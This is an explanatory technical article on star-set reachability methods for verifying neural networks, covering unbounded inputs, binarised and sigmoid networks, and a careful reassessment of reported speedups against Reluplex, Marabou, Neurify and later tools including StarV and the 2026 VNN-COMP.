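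Antal and colleagues tested unbounded inputs on 13 ACAS Xu networks by removing the upper limit on the aircraft's own speed from one property. With the limit, exact analysis proved 12 networks safe and over-approximate analysis proved 7. Without it, exact analysis proved 7 safe and over-approximate analysis proved none. Over-approximate analysis was also slower in most cases and exceeded the 30-minute time limit on four networks. Its single star is always unbounded, and so is the parameter that each crossing neuron adds. When exact analysis splits an unbounded star, only one of the two parts remains unbounded.

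### Jumps and binarised networks

Neighbouring pieces of a continuous function agree at their breakpoint, so the program can include that point in both stars without changing the reachable set. This does not hold at a jump. The sign function, for example, is 1 when x ≥ 0 and −1 when x < 0, but a predicate of the form Cα ≤ d cannot express the strict inequality x < 0. If the program uses x ≤ 0 instead, the negative star also contains x = 0 with the output −1, which the function never gives there. As with any over-approximation, a proof of safety is still valid, but a counterexample at exactly x = 0 may be false. Running the network on the counterexample would reveal this.

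The test for skipping a split also changes. For ReLU, u ≤ 0 is enough to put a neuron on the lower piece, but for the sign function u must be strictly negative. Rounding errors are also more serious, because a tiny error that gives a neuron the wrong sign changes ReLU's output only slightly but changes the sign function's output by 2.

Binarised networks use the sign function to reduce floating-point arithmetic, which makes them suitable for small devices. *Verifying Binary Neural Networks on Continuous Input Space using Star Reachability* (Ivashchenko, Choi and colleagues, 2023) added exact and over-approximate steps for these networks to NNV. In exact analysis, the program splits the star at a crossing neuron and sets that neuron's row in V to zero in both parts. It sets the neuron's entry in c to 1 in one part and −1 in the other. After a layer of sign functions, every row of V is zero,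 so each star is a single point, and its predicate records which inputs lead there. If every hidden layer uses the sign function, all the splitting happens in the first one, because in later layers each neuron has a single known value on each star. The program therefore needs no LPs to find the signs of neurons in those layers.

In over-approximate analysis, Ivashchenko and colleagues let a crossing neuron's output take any value from −1 to 1, whatever its input. Antal and colleagues use a tighter region for a step function. For a neuron with bounds [−1, 2], their region adds the constraints y ≤ 2x + 1 and y ≥ x − 1, which halve the area from 6 to 3. The looser box is faster to work with, however. After a whole layer of sign functions, the star depends only on the new parameters, which vary independently, so it is a zonotope. The program can then find the exact bounds of the next layer's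 neurons with short sums and no LPs.

On a network of 220 neurons, the exact version was up to 3,600 times faster than Marabou, and the over-approximate version was up to 5,700 times faster. Marabou, like Reluplex, is a solver based on satisfiability modulo theories. EEVBNN, a tool for binarised networks, outperformed the star method on the benchmarks that Ivashchenko and colleagues used. But EEVBNN allows only a finite set of input values, so its proofs do not cover the values in between.

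### Why smooth functions have no exact version

The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent curve everywhere, so no finite number of cuts can divide them into straight pieces. Suppose an input x between −1 and 1 feeds two neurons whose outputs are sigmoid(x) and sigmoid(2x). The possible pairs of outputs form a curve that no finite union of flat-sided sets can equal. Antal and colleagues note that reachability for such functions is undecidable in most cases, meaning that no algorithm can always answer it.

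Over-approximation still works because straight lines above and below the curve can enclose it, and *NNV* supports both functions this way. *Reachability Analysis of Sigmoidal Neural Networks* identifies the reliance on LP solvers as the main weakness of star sets for these networks. Its relaxed star can use back-substitution from DeepPoly, which finds a neuron's bounds by rewriting its value in terms of progressively earlier layers.

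## Judging the measured speedups

According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, the star-set method ran 20 to 1,400 times faster than Reluplex. This range is for the whole method, including the zonotope pre-filter. Measuring the filter's effect alone requires running the same program with and without it, as Bak and colleagues did with nnenum in 2020.

### What a ratio to Reluplex measures

Star sets were much faster than Reluplex even before they had a filter, as Link points out. In 2019, Tran and colleagues timed both methods on 17 ACAS Xu instances, each pairing one network with one property. On average, exact star-set analysis was 18.9 times faster than Reluplex, and over-approximate analysis was 118 times faster. The highest single ratio was 434, so star sets could achieve much of the 2021 range of speedups without a filter.

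The speedup for exact analysis depends heavily on hardware. Tran and colleagues ran it on 90 cores, while Reluplex did not use parallel computing. For property 3 on network 2-8, Reluplex took 653 seconds. Exact analysis took 790 seconds on one core, 80 on ten and 31 on 90, so with one core each, Reluplex was slightly faster.

Averaging the ratios also gives a quick instance as much weight as a slow one. The slowest of the 17 instances, property 1 on network 1-1, took Reluplex 5,986 seconds and exact analysis 1,481, a factor of only four. Over all 17, Reluplex needed about 15,200 seconds and exact analysis about 1,970, a factor of 7.7. The over-approximate runs used a single core, but their average speedup of 118 includes three runs that ended in "unknown".

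Another comparison in the 2019 paper is better evidence about star sets themselves. Tran and colleagues ran the older polytope method on the same 90 cores, and star sets were on average more than 70 times faster. The polytope method reached its one-hour limit on seven of the 17 instances.

The choice of instances also matters, and 11 of the 17 in the 2019 test used property 3. Bak and colleagues later tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, 180 instances in all, with a limit of ten minutes each. They compared the original NNV, which had no filter, with Marabou, the faster successor to Reluplex. NNV's exact analysis finished all 90 instances of properties 3 and 4 but none of the 90 for properties 1 and 2. Marabou finished 73 for properties 3 and 4 and 39 for properties 1 and 2, so it solved more instances overall but fewer for properties 3 and 4.

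### The same program with and without the filter

Bak and colleagues added their optimisations to nnenum one at a time and timed each version on the 180 instances. They used a six-core laptop, and only the last version ran in parallel. The table shows how many instances each version finished within ten minutes and how many seconds it took on three of them.

| Version of nnenum | Finished, of 180 | Property 3, network 1-4 | Property 1, network 1-1 | Property 2, network 1-6 |
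|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two LPs per neuron | 131 | 40 | 399 | over 600 |
| Two LPs, with zonotope | 131 | 8 | 359 | over 600 |
| Sample points | 147 | 19 | 166 | 517 |
| Sample points, with zonotope | 147 | 6 | 159 | 579 |
| The same, with eager bounding | 152 | 5 | 129 | 373 |
| The same, with simple contraction | 166 | 5 | 50 | 175 |
| The same, on 12 threads | 180 | 2 | 10 | 19 |

The zonotope made nnenum five times faster on property 3 with network 1-4, but only about 10% faster on property 1 with network 1-1. It did not help nnenum finish any more instances within the ten-minute limit, whether or not nnenum already used sample points.

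To make the pattern clearer, the next table shows the total time for each property over the 147 instances that nnenum finished with sample points. The totals are approximate because most of the published times are whole seconds.

| Property | Instances finished | Sample points only | Sample points and zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 5,740 s | 5,740 s |
| 2 | 43 | 3,810 s | 4,080 s |
| 3 | 45 | 810 s | 430 s |
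| 4 | 45 | 350 s | 180 s |

The filter roughly halved the time for properties 3 and 4, made no difference to property 1 and slowed property 2 by about 7%. Properties 1 and 2 accounted for most of the total time, so the overall saving was less than 3%.

The zonotope pre-filter helps less when stars split many times, because the zonotopes become looser as the stars split. For the inputs of property 3 on network 2-8, exact analysis produces only 421 stars, and adding the zonotope to plain LP bounds cut the time from 5 seconds to 1. On instances like property 2 on network 4-2, which has 484,555 paths, most zonotopes are too loose to determine which linear piece a neuron is on, so the program still has to solve the LPs after computing the zonotope ranges.

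That extra work probably explains some of the slowdown on property 2 with network 1-6, from 517 to 579 seconds. Some of it may be noise, because Bak and colleagues report both 597 and 655 seconds for single-threaded runs of property 2 on network 4-2. The filter also can save less time once the program uses sample points, because each LP decision then usually requires solving one LP instead of two.

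Contraction helps on the instances where the plain filter fails. It cut the time for property 1 on network 1-1 from 129 seconds to 50 and brought 14 more instances under the limit. For property 3 on the same network, where the plain filter already worked well, the time stayed at 58 seconds. The LP version of contraction was less useful, finishing 157 instances instead of 166 and increasing the time for property 3 there to 103 seconds. Contraction works by shrinking the zonotope, so its gains also come from carrying a zonotope, though not from the plain filter.

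### The gap between NNV and nnenum

Bak and colleagues also ran both star-set programs, the original NNV and the optimised nnenum, on property 9, which applies to network 3-3. Both explored 338,600 paths, but NNV took 12,576 seconds and nnenum took 88, which is 143 times faster. The filter accounts for only part of the speedup, because nnenum also used sample points, eager bounding, contraction and 12 threads, and is written in a different language.

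The first table gives an idea of how such a factor builds up. On property 1 with network 1-1, nnenum's time fell from 399 seconds with plain LP bounds to 10 seconds in its final version. Running on 12 threads accounts for a factor of five, and the other changes together account for a factor of eight.

The order of the search also affects speed, though not on property 9, where the network is safe and the program has to explore every path. The 2019 algorithm takes all stars through one layer before starting the next, while nnenum follows one star to the end of the network and stops if it finds a violation. This change alone raised the number of instances finished from about 90 to about 120, with most of the gain on unsafe networks.

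Bak and colleagues use property 9 to show how much an implementation can affect conclusions about a method. Neurify, which computes rough bounds and splits the input set where they are too loose, took 393 seconds. ERAN, which combines zonotopes with integer programming, took 318 seconds using a strategy that its developers had hard-coded for this property. The strategy divides the inputs into 6,300 regions, and the timing excludes the time spent finding that number. Enumerating paths looks like a poor approach when these two tools are compared with the original NNV, but a good one when they are compared with nnenum.

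nnenum does not always win, however. Neurify finished 173 of the 180 instances and was usually faster on those, especially for property 1. This property counts an output as unsafe only if the "clear of conflict" score exceeds 1,500, and on network 1-1 the score always stays below 1. A very rough bound is enough to prove that, and Neurify needed 0.1 seconds, while nnenum explored every path and needed 10. Property 7 covers the entire input space of its network. nnenum explored hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation, which took 5,948 seconds compared with Neurify's 804.

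### Whether star sets are less conservative

The 2021 abstract also describes star sets as less conservative than recent zonotope and abstract-domain (DeepPoly) methods, meaning their over-approximations are tighter. In the 2019 test, over-approximate analysis with a single star proved 14 of the 17 instances safe, while the abstract-domain method proved 6 and the zonotope method 5.

Five of those verdicts are doubtful. Tran and colleagues list property 2 as safe on networks 1-3, 2-1, 2-2, 2-3 and 5-1, but Bak and colleagues list all five as unsafe, and both nnenum and Neurify found violations. The two papers may have used different input ranges for property 2. If they used the same ranges, the 2019 verdicts are wrong, including two safety proofs from the single star. The ranking is the same without these five instances. The single star proved all of the other 12, the abstract-domain method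 6 and the zonotope method 5.

This precision takes time: the single star usually needed about 6 seconds per instance, while the zonotope method needed about 0.1 seconds or less. The abstract-domain method also took about 6 seconds, but this does not show how fast DeepPoly is, because Tran and colleagues wrote their own version of it for NNV and computed its neuron bounds by solving LPs. The later tool paper *NNV* describes a "back-tracking" method that estimates these bounds instead.

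Tran and colleagues also tested five networks that recognise handwritten digits. For one image of the digit 1, they looked for the largest change to every pixel at which each method could still prove that the network's answer stays the same. On the three networks with several hidden layers, the single star's limit was 4% to 24% higher than the zonotope's and 4% to 6% higher than the abstract domain's. On the two networks with one hidden layer, all three methods gave the same limit. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) reports a similar advantage for image networks. Its version of the star, whose centre and columns are images, was less conservative than zonotope and polytope methods, and faster on deep networks.

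A single star can still be far from exact. On the smallest digit network, exact analysis proved a limit at least 21% higher than the single star's. Bak and colleagues found that NNV's single-star method settled only 68 of the 180 ACAS Xu instances. Forty-five of the 180 are unsafe, so no over-approximate method could have settled them, but the single star also failed on about half of the 135 safe ones. It saved little time on the instances it proved, because nnenum's exact analysis was quick on them too. The largest difference was 1.2 seconds for the single star against 3.1 for nnenum.

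### Larger networks

Exact analysis soon becomes impractical on image networks. The smallest digit network had 140 neurons, fewer than an ACAS Xu network, but it had 784 inputs instead of 5. Exact analysis ran out of memory on this network when Tran and colleagues increased the pixel changes further, and it reached the one-hour limit on the other four networks.

Bak and colleagues ran nnenum on networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs, and it succeeded when the changes to the input were small enough. They still consider path enumeration "the wrong approach" for such networks, because the number of paths quickly becomes too large. They expect methods that start from an over-approximation and refine it to work better. The zonotope pre-filter does not change this, because it speeds up the sign test for each neuron without reducing the number of paths.

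More recent work on star sets has focused on memory use. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2025) present a Python tool that stores stars for image networks as sparse matrices, which record only the non-zero entries. They tested it on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, with a 12-hour time limit.

| Pixels that may change | StarV | nnenum |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 643 s | 744 s |
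| 400 | 1,089 s | 1,355 s |
| 1,000 | 2,512 s | over 12 hours |
| 3,000 | 7,709 s | out of memory |

NNV ran out of memory in all four cases. In a separate VGG16 test in which 20 pixels could change, StarV needed at most 39 MB for its sets, while NNV needed up to 590 MB. These results show that the sets fit in memory, but they guarantee very little about the classifier, because each pixel could change by only a thousandth of one brightness level on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

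On smaller digit networks, StarV was up to 8.5 times faster than NNV. It was also faster on property 2 of ACAS Xu with network 1-6, taking 1,287 seconds compared with NNV's 13,740. nnenum took 1.6 seconds on the same instance, but it stops at the first counterexample, while StarV and NNV search for all of them. StarV needs the complete set because it also calculates how likely a violation is. On this instance, 80,621 of its 376,352 output stars reached the unsafe region.

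### Star-based tools in the 2026 competition

The most recent broad comparison of verification tools is the VNN-COMP of July 2026. Ladner and colleagues list NNV in fifth place, its new Python successor n2v in eighth, and nnenum in eleventh. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on graphics processors and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose.

Vibecheck, from Bak's group at Stony Brook University, came second. It combines star sets with zonotopes, linear bounds and integer programming, and searches through cases on graphics processors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

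The ranking is weak evidence of speed, because a tool gets the same points for any correct answer within the time limit. The final score is a sum over benchmarks, so tools that handle many kinds of network have an advantage. nnenum entered only 12 of the 30 benchmarks and finished behind SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that entered all of them.

The pre-filter is still part of NNV's competition entry. NNV usually begins by running the network on sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries relaxed over-approximate analysis, then the tighter over-approximation with the zonotope pre-filter, and finally exact analysis where feasible.
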